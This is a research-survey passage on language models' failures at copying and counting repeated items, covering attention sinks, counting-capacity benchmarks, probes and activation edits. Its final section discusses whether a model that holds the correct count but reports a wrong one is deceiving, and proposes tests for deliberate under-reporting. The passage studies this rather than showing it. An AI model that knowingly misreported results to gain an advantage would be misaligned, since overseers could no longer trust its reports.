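In all three training runs, the two-layer model copied perfectly at every tested length up to 2,000 letters. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, longer than any string in training, its average accuracy was at least 98% on each kind of string. At 5,008 letters, just past the range of the remainders, accuracy fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on strings made of long blocks. On strings of one repeated letter, where confusing two positions causes an error only if one of them holds the end marker, accuracy was 73%, 91% and 3% in the three runs. The sharp fall at the predicted length is good evidence that the trained network uses the remainders.

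These small models learned only to copy. Wen and colleagues tried their row-and-column encoding in models trained on web text, but Guo and colleagues have not yet tested VO-rotation in such models. Rotating value vectors could interfere with the meanings they carry in ordinary language.

### When repeats look like the start of a text

Older open models also drifted into unrelated text after repeating a word for a while. LLaMA-1, which Meta released in 2023, went from repeating "poem" to describing how the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention sinks.

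An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives more attention than any other in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and similar models. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

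In LLaMA-2, the heads of the first attention layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, so its value vector isn't mixed with any others. A few neurons (single units in an MLP block), which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to this and add very large numbers to the residual stream at that position. Later layers then attend strongly to the first token.

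A long run of one word produces nearly the same signal as that word alone at the start of a text, because averaging identical vectors changes nothing. Words before the run do change the average, but with k of them and n repeats, their share of the attention shrinks roughly as k/n. Yona and colleagues prove that the vector of the last repeat approaches that of the word alone as n grows. The proof holds for RoPE and any other bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys, so it does not cover VO-rotation, which acts on the values.

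To test this account, the team gave LLaMA-2 prompts that each repeated one word 1,200 times, using several different words, and switched off the sink neurons. The unusually large vectors shrank, both at the start marker and in the repeats. The same happened in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. This shows that the neurons produce the large vectors, but it does not yet show that the large vectors cause the drift.

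Their correction bears more directly on that. It takes the sink neuron's activity at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, and applies that value at every later position, so that only the real first token can act as a sink. Yona and colleagues report that this resolves the drift, but they support the claim with sample outputs and give no success rate. The correction changed LLaMA-2's scores on five standard tests by less than one percentage point each. Mistral lost about 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five, and the largest loss was 1.83 points, for LLaMA-1 on a test of truthfulness.

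If blocking one misplaced signal is enough to stop the drift, the drift can be explained without a change of goal, because the block doesn't change the model's instructions or give it a new reason to keep going. Someone who saw only the output might suppose that the model had grown tired of the task or had decided to write about something else.

The account is not complete. The repeated word became a sink after about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1 but only after about 4,000 in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, and some words, such as "dust", never became sinks in LLaMA-2. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) later tested the central idea in another way, by forcing the 16th token in ordinary text to attend only to itself. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of heads whose average attention to this token exceeded 30% rose from 0.1% to 74%. The effect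 appeared in all five models, though it was much weaker in Mistral. Changing the RoPE position of the first token made little difference.

The same team then gave the models 64 copies of one word with no start marker. In the Llama model, very large values appeared at every position. When one of the first few tokens was a different word, the values shrank from that word onwards. The effect did not need hundreds of repeats here, presumably because no earlier text diluted the average. Three of the five models showed the pattern clearly. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, where every position in a run of identical tokens resembled a sink.

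Newer designs may remove this cause. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that some add a gate that lets an attention head output nothing, so the head no longer needs a sink. The overruns in GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries may therefore have a different cause from the drift in LLaMA.

Recent open models also get stuck repeating themselves when nobody has asked them to. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations, it fell into a loop in seven of eight attempts. In one, the first 47 names were mostly right, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". Reversing the output of a single neuron removed the loops on the prompts used to find it. On new prompts, edits of this kind reduced the number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts across four Gemma models. The edits differed from model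 to model, and the team found no common circuit behind the loops.

Listing constellations requires outside knowledge, so it is not a trivially specified task. But the model numbered its list correctly to 88 even while repeating the same name 41 times. Each number showed how far it had got, which an unnumbered run of one word does not.

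## Counting identical items: how far models get

In 2024 chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The popular explanation is that models receive tokens rather than letters. GPT-4, for example, receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry". *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues) calls this a fundamental limitation, though the models in its small-scale experiments did learn letter-level skills, suddenly and late in training. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of letter-level tasks, treats the effect of tokens as an open question because earlier studies disagree.

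Tokens do not make counting letters impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could store how many times each letter occurs in each token and add up the stored numbers. For the r's in "strawberry", that is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Only experiments can settle whether real models fail because of their tokens.

### Letters in a word

Xu and Ma (2025), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the common explanations one by one. They drew 500 English words at random and asked nine models how many times a given letter appeared in each. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time. The other eight, small open models from 2024 or earlier, scored between 27.2% and 60.8%.

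If tokenization causes the errors, models should do better when each letter is its own token. Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters and, in another test, made the tokenizer split the word into single letters. Neither change helped consistently, and some models did worse.

Another conjecture is that models have seen too little text written letter by letter. To test this, Xu and Ma spelled out film reviews in single letters and asked models whether each review was positive or negative. The models did only slightly worse than on normal text. This is weaker evidence, because a model can recognise a spelled-out word without being able to count its letters.

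The third conjecture, from theoretical work, was that models make more errors on words with many different letters. In GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy was not clearly linked to the number of different letters, but it fell as words grew beyond about ten letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports a similar pattern for eight models and 10,000 words. Errors did not depend on how common a word or its tokens were, but rose mainly with the number of letters that occurred more than once.

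Writing out the steps did help. Llama 3 counted two a's in "confusable" when asked directly, but correctly counted one when it spelled the word out first. GPT-4o scored close to 100% on all four of Xu and Ma's word tasks when it reasoned in writing, and models trained for programming solved them by writing a short Python program. These models could evidently count the letters in a word but often didn't when they answered at once. Llama 3's score also varied with the wording, from 22.4% to 55.4% across five rephrasings of the same question.

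The token explanation is still partly right. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked for the number of a's. In one format the letters ran together, so a token usually held several. In another, quotation marks and commas made each letter a separate token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

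| Length of string | Letters together, direct answer | Letters separate, direct answer | Letters together, written steps | Letters separate, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 |

Separate tokens helped greatly when the model wrote out its steps, but only on the shortest strings when it answered directly. This partly reconciles the two studies, because Xu and Ma did not ask for written steps in their token tests. A model can also spell a familiar word from memory, but not a random string.

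Leading models now correctly count the r's in "strawberry". According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models still failed on small variations in November 2025, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper also gives evidence that developers have trained recent models on the original question, which makes it a poor test of counting.

### Measuring counting capacity

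In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked them to reply with the number of times "a" occurred, as a single whole number and without using tools. This is a cleaner test than counting letters inside words because commas separate the items. The first version of the study, from May 2026, covered just over 100 model variants and concluded that models only imitate rule-following. The November version covers 205 models and draws narrower conclusions.

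Each test starts with one item and lengthens the sequence, usually by one item at a time, with one question per length. Only the exact number counts as correct. The first error is a poor measure of how far a model can count, because it is often an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first error.

Dai and Fan therefore look for the length that best divides the record into a mostly correct part and a mostly incorrect part. Suppose a possible dividing point has n₁ questions below it, of which the model answered c₁ correctly, and n₂ above it, of which it answered c₂ correctly. The estimated accuracies are p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂, and the fit of that dividing point is

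ℓ = c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The counting capacity is the dividing point with the highest ℓ, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. If a model is right at 48 of the first 50 lengths and at 3 of the next 20, a division at 50 gives ℓ ≈ −16.9, while a single accuracy for all 70 lengths gives −40.9. Dai and Fan accept a division only if it improves ℓ by more than the logarithm of the number of questions, which is about 4.2 here. This division improves ℓ by about 24, so they would accept it.

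The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning mode on. All these models can process far longer texts. Dai and Fan grouped the models by release year and found that median capacity grew 1.6-fold, from 35 in 2023 to 56 in 2026, while the median advertised context window grew about 80-fold, from 12,288 tokens to a million. However, the 2023 group contains only four models. Since 2024, when the median was 27, capacity has doubled and the context window has grown about eightfold.

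The table shows some of the models that Dai and Fan measured both with and without reasoning mode.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
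| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Newer models can be worse at counting identical items. Counting capacity fell by more than three quarters between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, although scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, rose.

A second test of the same model can give a capacity 20% to 30% higher or lower, so small differences in the table mean little. Capacity is still stable enough to identify a model. When Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered access to several Claude models, every Claude name they scanned had a capacity of 460 to 480 and made the same errors at the same lengths. The reseller later confirmed that it was using a single model for all the names.

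### What happens at the limit

A model's count is nearly always exactly right below its capacity and soon becomes useless above it. In repeated tests of ten models, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% as the sequence grew by 26 items, about a tenth of the capacity. This sharp drop suggests that models don't estimate length the way a person estimates the size of a crowd, because errors would then probably grow gradually from the start. But in the open models that Dai and Fan examined internally, a weakened signal of the count persisted after the answers had gone wrong.

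Many of the wrong answers are round numbers, especially multiples of 10 and 100. In the May data, the most common wrong answer was 500, even when the true count was far from it. A learned prior toward round numbers would explain this, since they are common in text and a model that has lost count still has to give a number. That prior may not explain why the model lost count.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose capacity is about 350, makes a more peculiar error. Just past its limit, it got 47 of 56 counts wrong, and 32 of those wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. For example, it might answer 197 for a sequence of 297 items. The last digit was right in 49 of the 56 answers. When Dai and Fan asked for the last digit alone, the model got it right in 233 of 240 tests, on sequences of up to 479 items.

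The error also appeared when the model had to write the number in English words, so it can't be explained as a correct total with the first digit written wrongly. The model reasons before it answers, and it may drop a block of a hundred somewhere in that reasoning. A smaller model, Gemma 4, makes a similar error without reasoning first, and its most common wrong answer is ten too low.

The choice of symbol can greatly affect how far a model counts. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of item and separator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted to 370 when commas separated the a's, to 141 with spaces and to 42 with the section sign (§). GPT-5.4 fell from 189 with commas to 31 with section signs, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at about 350. The separator would make no difference to a program that kept a simple tally.

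Across the 16 models, the number of tokens accounted for only about 1% of this variation in a given model's capacity. The models ranked in roughly the same order for each combination, and differences between models accounted for 77% of the total variation (on a logarithmic scale). That share was only 39% in a separate group of six open models with more similar capacities, so a test with a's and commas measures a model's capacity only approximately.

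### Learning to count past the training examples

Children who have learned to count a few objects eventually grasp that one more object means the next number word, and can then count as far as they know the words. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, studied whether small neural networks take the same step. They trained transformers of one, two or four layers to output a running count, then tested them on more items than any training example had contained.

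When the training data included the number sequence, the transformers reproduced it perfectly but scored 0% on the longer counts. Chang and Bisk then started some training examples from a higher number, for example by labelling three items 41, 42 and 43. This trained the models to continue from large numbers without showing them a large group. In the best of five training runs, a four-layer transformer with RoPE reached 98.9% on the longer counts. Transformers with the other position encodings scored between 46% and 84%.

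The best position encoding depended on the task. When sequences mixed several kinds of item and the model had to count each kind separately, the four-layer RoPE model scored 52.5% on sequences longer than those in training, while a transformer with no position encoding scored 100%. The RoPE model also failed to count modulo 10, where 9 is followed by 0, even at the lengths it was trained on.

Older recurrent networks passed every test. Such a network reads one item at a time and updates a single internal state, so it can add one at each step. A transformer processes all the items in parallel and can build on earlier results only by passing them up through a fixed number of layers. The small experiments make it less surprising that a model can have learned all the numbers up to a million and still lose count at 50. But the large models that Dai and Fan tested have many more layers and far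 more training data, so their limits may have other causes.

### Why written steps rarely help

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning mode on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the models used about 224 times as many tokens with it on. Reasoning mode could be expected to help more, since it lets a model write "1, 2, 3" and so on, one number for each item. For half of the models, the change was between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

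In 16 of the 77 cases, the model hit the 8,192-token output limit before it clearly failed at counting. Dai and Fan repeated those tests with four times the limit. Some DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning then reached 70 or more, but the median change across all 77 cases rose only from zero to one item.

A model can still miscount a long run of a's when it numbers each one, probably because nothing in the original sequence marks which "a" is the 57th. When it spells out "strawberry", it can match each letter it writes to a place in the word. With a run of a's, it can keep writing numbered letters but has to know when to stop, which is the same difficulty it has when copying a long run of one letter.

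Dai and Fan read 697 pieces of written reasoning that led to wrong answers, and many fit this account. In 247 of them, the model had counted a list it made up instead of the one in the prompt. Of these lists, 96 continued past the true end and 125 stopped at a round number. One model counted to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual string. In another 151 cases, the model did count the actual items but made a mistake, such as getting the size of the last group wrong.

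In 434 of the 697 cases, the final number did not follow from the model's written reasoning. This also happened with correct answers. One model with a capacity of 132 gave up counting at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the visible text may leave out steps the model took.

These failures don't seem to come from a lack of effort, at least if effort means computation. Beyond the limit, models used a median of about 2,100 reasoning tokens when they answered correctly and about 2,700 when they gave a wrong number. When they gave no number, they typically used about 6,400, often because they counted again and again until they ran out of tokens.

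### Tasks with a value that can be written down

Models can carry out many steps in a row when each step has its own words. Dai and Fan gave three models tasks in which every line is different and changes a running value. In one, the model started with a number and applied a list of additions and subtractions. In another, it followed a chain of words, each pointing to the next. In a third, it received the rules of a simple four-state machine and had to give the final state after a long series of inputs.

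Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 identical items, followed chains of about 300 links and had not reached its limit on the other two tasks at 320 steps. GPT-5.6 Terra, which could count 115, completed 320 steps on all three tasks. The comparison is less informative for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which could count 352 items, more than the 320 steps at which the tests stopped. On one task it reached its limit at 276 steps, below its counting limit.

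In a larger experiment, the model reads a list of swaps among four objects and has to say where one of them ends up. Of 13 models tested with and without reasoning, 12 could follow longer lists with reasoning, by a median factor of 4.6, while the typical gain in counting was 7%. Many of the results with reasoning are rough, because models ran out of tokens or the data did not establish a clear limit, but the contrast is still large. As before, the explanation is that a model can write "after the swap of B and C, the red object is in C" and return to the right line of the list.

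### Calling a program instead

A model can call a program to do the counting. Any programming language can count a million a's instantly, and the models Xu and Ma tested did well when they wrote code. But these failures still matter in practice when the sequence exists only in the prompt, because the model has to copy it into the call.

Dai and Fan tested the copying step by itself. They gave two models a tool for recording a sequence and told them to call it with an exact copy of the a's in the prompt, without asking for a count. One model copied correctly up to 420 items, compared with a counting capacity of 352. Beyond that it left out whole blocks, making its copies 50 to 200 items short. The other model copied correctly up to 448 items, five times its counting capacity of 89. Beyond that it repeated material, making some copies up to 475 items too long.

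The result comes from only these two models, so it is unclear how widely it holds. It also partly supports the objection, because a model that can count to 89 but copy 448 items into a program would gain a lot from using one. However, the program cannot detect errors in its input, so it will return an exact count of a corrupted list.

### Counting and long tasks

Counting identical letters has little practical use, so whether these results matter in practice depends on whether counting capacity is related to other abilities. The May version of the study concluded that counting and problem-solving compete for the same internal resource. The November version tested this by having two models count while doing another task, and repeated each test five times. Following a chain of words reduced Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual value. A grid puzzle reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's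 to 81%, but harmless text of similar length reduced it to 91%, and the difference may be due to chance. Another task had seemed to reduce both models' capacities sharply in single tests, but the effect disappeared when the tests were repeated.

Dai and Fan also compared counting capacity with scores on 66 benchmarks. The most notable correlation was with the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Across 24 models the rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Because better models tend to be better at everything, Dai and Fan adjusted for general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks, and the correlation was still 0.74. It also remained statistically significant after they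 corrected for testing so many benchmarks.

It is less certain that counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon. Adding it to the general index improved predictions on average, but the uncertainty range included both no improvement and worse predictions. Over four Claude Opus releases, the time horizon rose from 100 minutes to 719 while counting capacity stayed near 600. Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is either necessary or sufficient for long work by AI agents.

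## Correct counts that do not reach the answer

When a model gives a wrong total, it may never have computed the right number, or it may have computed it but failed to turn it into the answer. The first problem requires a better way of counting, whereas the second might need only a small change near the output. The distinction also matters for questions about goals, because a model that computes the right number and writes another looks as if it might be withholding something.

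Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone which of these has happened. They have to examine the network's internal vectors, and those who don't work for the company that built the model can do this only if its weights are open. Nearly all the results below therefore come from open-weight models, many of them small, and the leading commercial models may work differently.

### Ten apples in a small Llama model

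Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five open models a list containing the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how often the word appeared. Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, answered 8, as did Qwen2.5-1.5B. The larger Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models correctly answered 10. Each "apple" was a single token in every model, so the tokenizer did not cause the errors.

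Venkatesh ran each prompt with ten random seeds and got the same answer every time. This is expected with greedy decoding, so the ten runs of each prompt amount to one observation.

Llama-3.2-1B also answered 8 for lists of 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15 apples, so it was right only for the list of eight. It answered 8 for ten copies of "cat" or "the", but correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1. Putting commas between the words corrected Llama-3.2-3B's answer but not Llama-3.2-1B's. The paper gives conflicting results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Commas corrected its answer according to the main table, but no separator did according to the appendix.

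Venkatesh looked for the count inside the network by fitting a linear probe at each layer to the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The probes used 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeats, and each prediction was for a prompt left out of the fitting. In Llama-3.2-1B, R², the share of the variation in the true counts that the predictions account for, was above 0.99 from the first layer onward. Before the first layer it was below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

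Venkatesh then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, to see which number the model would favour if it stopped there. On the ten-apple prompt, the leading number was 12 both before layer 14 and after the attention part of that layer. The MLP block then changed it to 8. The correct answer, 10, remained among the five most likely tokens but ranked below 8.

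Venkatesh concludes that this MLP block overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer, but that description is misleading. The leading number going into the block was 12 for every list tested between 7 and 15 apples, so the output step would not have produced the right count from that vector either. As the table shows, switching the block off did not produce the correct answer for ten apples.

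| Apples in the list | Normal answer | Answer with the block switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

The block influences the answer at some lengths, but for ten apples the model still answered 8 without it, so other parts of the network must also support that number. The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is stronger. When Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP block with its average output on lists of different words, the answer for ten apples moved from 14 to 11. The edited model was right for 8, 9 and 11 apples and one too high for 12. Late blocks can therefore push a model towards a wrong number, but removing their influence does not reliably correct the answer.

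### Limits of the probe evidence

In all of Venkatesh's probe prompts for repeated words, the count equals the length of the list. Every extra apple also moves the last token one place further from the start, so a probe that detected only that token's position would predict the count equally well. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the larger Qwen models, counted ten apples correctly but still answered 10 when one of the ten words was "banana", so its correct answer may have reflected the length of the list more than the number of apples.

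The prompt also determines the count, so a powerful enough formula could extract it from almost any faithful record of the prompt, even if the network had done no counting. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore treats a comparison with what can be reconstructed from the input as an essential part of such research. A linear probe reduces the problem because a linear formula can do little counting of its own.

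Even a genuine count may have no effect on a model's answer, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Huang and Chang (2025) give an example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using an image model they had trained to count black shapes without mistakes. They copied internal vectors from a picture with two shapes into the model's processing of a picture with one, and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2.

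In the last layers, probes could read the total from the vectors at the shapes' positions more than 90% of the time, yet copying these vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate at the same positions, but copying the vectors did change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that by the last layers the model had already gathered the information it needed at other positions, so nothing later depended on the total at the shapes.

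*RepProbe* (2026), a study of video models that miscount repeated actions, makes the opposing argument that any count a linear probe finds in the last layer is in a form the output step could use. The output step is itself linear, apart from a rescaling of the vector, so the probe is no more powerful than the output step. This shows that a different output step could deliver the count, but the model's own may not respond to it.

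In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) compared the direction along which the count varied with the vectors that the output step uses to score digits, in models from three families. The direction was almost at right angles to these vectors, with a cosine of at most 0.032, which is about what one would expect from unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions.

Adjusting the output step alone did not solve the problem in Qwen3-8B. Garcia retrained only the vectors for the nine digits. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, but it was 0% when the model wrote its answer freely. Training a small addition to the attention layers raised accuracy on free answers to about 83%, so the obstacle evidently lies partly in how information reaches the end of the prompt.

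*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found that models counting a letter within a word lost some information about the count before answering. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes recovered the count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time, but less often from the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The last two layers then further lowered the probability of the correct number in favour of 1, the model's habitual answer.

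In some cases, a model's count does reach the output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe predicted this number with an R² of 0.985. Despite this close linear fit, the paper reports that the count follows a curve through six dimensions rather than a straight line. Replacing the part of the vector that encoded 42 characters with the part for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Unlike the probe result, this shows that the model uses the count.

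### Seven models with different wrong numbers

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail to count in the same way. They gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, each asking how many items were in a bracketed list such as "beach door window letter bird". The lists had 3 to 15 items, drawn from common English words, rare words, words in other languages or random strings.

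The models made different mistakes on identical prompts. When the correct count was odd, Qwen2.5-32B tended to answer with a nearby even number. With common words, it counted every 10-item list correctly but only 5% of 11-item lists, for which it usually answered 12. It was right on 75% of 12-item lists and on none of the 15-item lists. Gemma 2 27B also did worse on odd lengths. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, while OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with a few numbers in the middle of the range. A single limit on attention would not obviously produce such different patterns.

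The number of tokens doesn't explain the errors either. A list of random strings had about four times as many tokens as a list of common words, but all seven models counted its items more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Ait Hou and colleagues note that random strings are also more distinctive, which may make them easier to keep apart.

The team looked for the right count inside the models using a separate set of 520 lists of common words. It fitted probes to the last layer, at the position where the answer begins, and rounded their predictions to whole numbers. The table compares the models' answers with the probes' accuracy on the lists that the models got wrong.

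| Model | Correct answers (%) | Probe correct when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2 | 90.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5 | 96.4 |

Always guessing the most common true length among the lists a model got wrong would have been right only 11% to 26% of the time, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 7%. The results are therefore much stronger evidence than Venkatesh's 13 prompts that a value close to the true count is still present in the last layer. They do not distinguish the count from the position of the last token, because the common words in the example lists are single tokens, so a longer list again means a later last token.

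The probes also depended on being trained on lengths in the same range. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted one on lists of 3 to 10 items from Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 10 for all of them and never got the count right. When they left out a single length from 11 to 14 but trained on its neighbours, the probe predicted the omitted length correctly more than 70% of the time. If the model stored the tally as one steadily growing quantity, the first probe should have been able to predict counts above 10.

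If a late block corrupts a correct count, weakening or reversing that block should help. The team multiplied the output of a late MLP block by −0.5, which reverses its contribution and halves its size. They chose the layer using half of the failures at 11, 13 and 15 items and tested the edit on the other half. The edit corrected about 20% of these failures in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, although Gemma has the same trouble with odd numbers. Overall, the edit made Qwen less accurate, fixing 84 answers and breaking 182.

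Early trials had looked far more promising. One edit fixed six of eight failures in Qwen, and a similar trial suggested a success rate of about 69% in Gemma. But the team had searched many layers for the best result, and with so few examples, some layer was likely to do well by chance.

The models did much better when they listed the items before giving the total. Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B then got 97% to 100% right. Every item in these lists has a name, unlike the letters in a long run, so the names show which items the model has already counted.

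The preference for even numbers probably comes from training. Before post-training, Qwen2.5-32B did 47 percentage points worse on odd lengths than on even ones, and the gap was 77 points in the version trained to follow instructions. Ait Hou and colleagues could not identify the training data responsible, but a learned prior for certain answers fits both the errors and their variation between models well.

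### Editing the count

Dai and Fan had six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters count runs of identical items and answer immediately. Probes at the last token of the prompt predicted the count with an R² of 0.94 to 0.999 at all four depths tested. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 50, though, even an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of about 1.4 items, enough to make many rounded predictions wrong.

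Dai and Fan therefore also checked how often the rounded prediction was exactly right. Within the range that a model could count, the best probe was right 69% to 96% of the time. In three of the six models, the probe was 19 to 38 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, judged by their first token. In the other three, the two were about equally accurate.

They then changed the readable count at the last token to see whether the answer would follow. It almost never did, at any depth in any model, even when the edit was large. The readable count seemed to reflect the number of items without determining the answer.

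The full vector at that position does control the answer. When Dai and Fan copied in the last layer's vector from a prompt with a different count, each model produced the first token of that prompt's answer in all 20 trials. The same happened when they also reset the count that the probe reads to its old value. The answer therefore depends on other parts of the vector, not on the count that the probe reads, even though that count accompanies it.

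Edits earlier in the text had more effect. At each item, the network's vectors also contain a readable count of the items so far. Dai and Fan shifted this count by up to eight across a long stretch of items, at a middle depth of the network. In three of the six models, the answer moved in the same direction, by 0.20 to 0.52 items for each item of shift. Random edits of the same size mostly had little effect. In the other three models, shifting the count hardly changed the answer, perhaps because those models use the count at a depth that Dai and Fan did not test.

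The same three models also responded when Dai and Fan replaced the vectors for the last eight to twelve items with vectors from a sequence of a different length, left the text unchanged and added more items at the end. A model that carried on from the transplanted count should answer with that count plus the number of added items. Answers matched this sum exactly in 10 of 13 trials with gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 with Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. Putting a sequence's own vectors back changed nothing. These models seem to carry a running count forward, at least imperfectly, and to use it for their answers.

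Dai and Fan also separated count from length by mixing the target item with others. Probes recovered the two quantities along nearly unrelated directions, so the count was not just a by-product of position. But the models answered only 10% to 48% of these questions correctly, even when the counts were well within the range they could handle for identical items. Probes fitted to the mixed sequences gave the exact count more often than the model did in three of the six cases. Probes fitted to identical items did not work on the mixed sequences, so the network does not appear to store counts in one general form.

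Beyond a model's counting capacity, however, no probe at any depth found the exact count more than 11% of the time, and the probes were less accurate than the models' own answers. In the earliest layer tested, the predicted count still rose with the true count, but more slowly than it did within capacity. In the last layer, it fell as the true count rose.

### Whether the model knows the count

The evidence that a model knows the count is strongest for short lists. Ait Hou and colleagues could usually use a probe to read the right number from the last layer when the answer was wrong, and listing the items first let three of the models answer almost perfectly. For these models and lists, the failure is mainly in producing the number directly. Saying that the models know the count is still generous, because the team did not show that the value the probe reads plays any part in the answer.

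The claim that models hold a correct count but fail to report it does not hold up for long runs of identical items. When runs exceeded the model's counting capacity, tests found a vague signal of size but no exact count. Other methods might still find one, since Dai and Fan used only linear probes at four depths.

The case of Llama-3.2-1B and the ten apples falls in between. A probe can predict the number 10 from the model's vectors, but position may explain the prediction, and no edit has made the model answer 10. The evidence suggests that the prompt's length left a clear trace inside the network, but the network did not turn it into the right answer.

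### Why this is not yet deception

If a model holds the correct count but writes a wrong one, it may not be lying, even though a liar also knows the truth and says something else. Someone who writes last year's date on a form in January knows what year it is, and would say so if asked, but writes the old year out of habit. This is not a lie, because the person is not trying to make anyone believe the wrong date.

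A false answer is deceptive in the ordinary sense only if it serves to mislead, and the counting experiments show no sign of this. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for lists of several lengths, including one for which 8 was right, and counted correctly when the repeated item was a 1. The prompts gave it nothing to gain from a wrong total. A learned habit explains this pattern, so there is no need to assume an intention to mislead.

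Evidence of deception would have to connect the false answer to its effect on the reader. Researchers could tell a model that it must process every item it reports, and see whether it starts to report too few. If it did, but gave the right total when a low number brought no advantage, a simple failure to report the count would not be enough to explain the low totals. Researchers could also edit the internal count to see whether the model uses the true number to choose the false one. A model that deliberately reports two fewer than it has counted should change its answer when the internal count changes.

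Comparing counting errors with lies told on instruction could help too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work in which internal representations related to truth changed when researchers told models to deceive. Finding the same change during ordinary counting errors would be a reason to investigate further, although a probe for truth, like a probe for counts, can pick up unrelated features. As with any claim about misaligned goals, researchers must also show that the model can give the right number under the same conditions.

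## Mechanical tasks whose correct answer is improbable text

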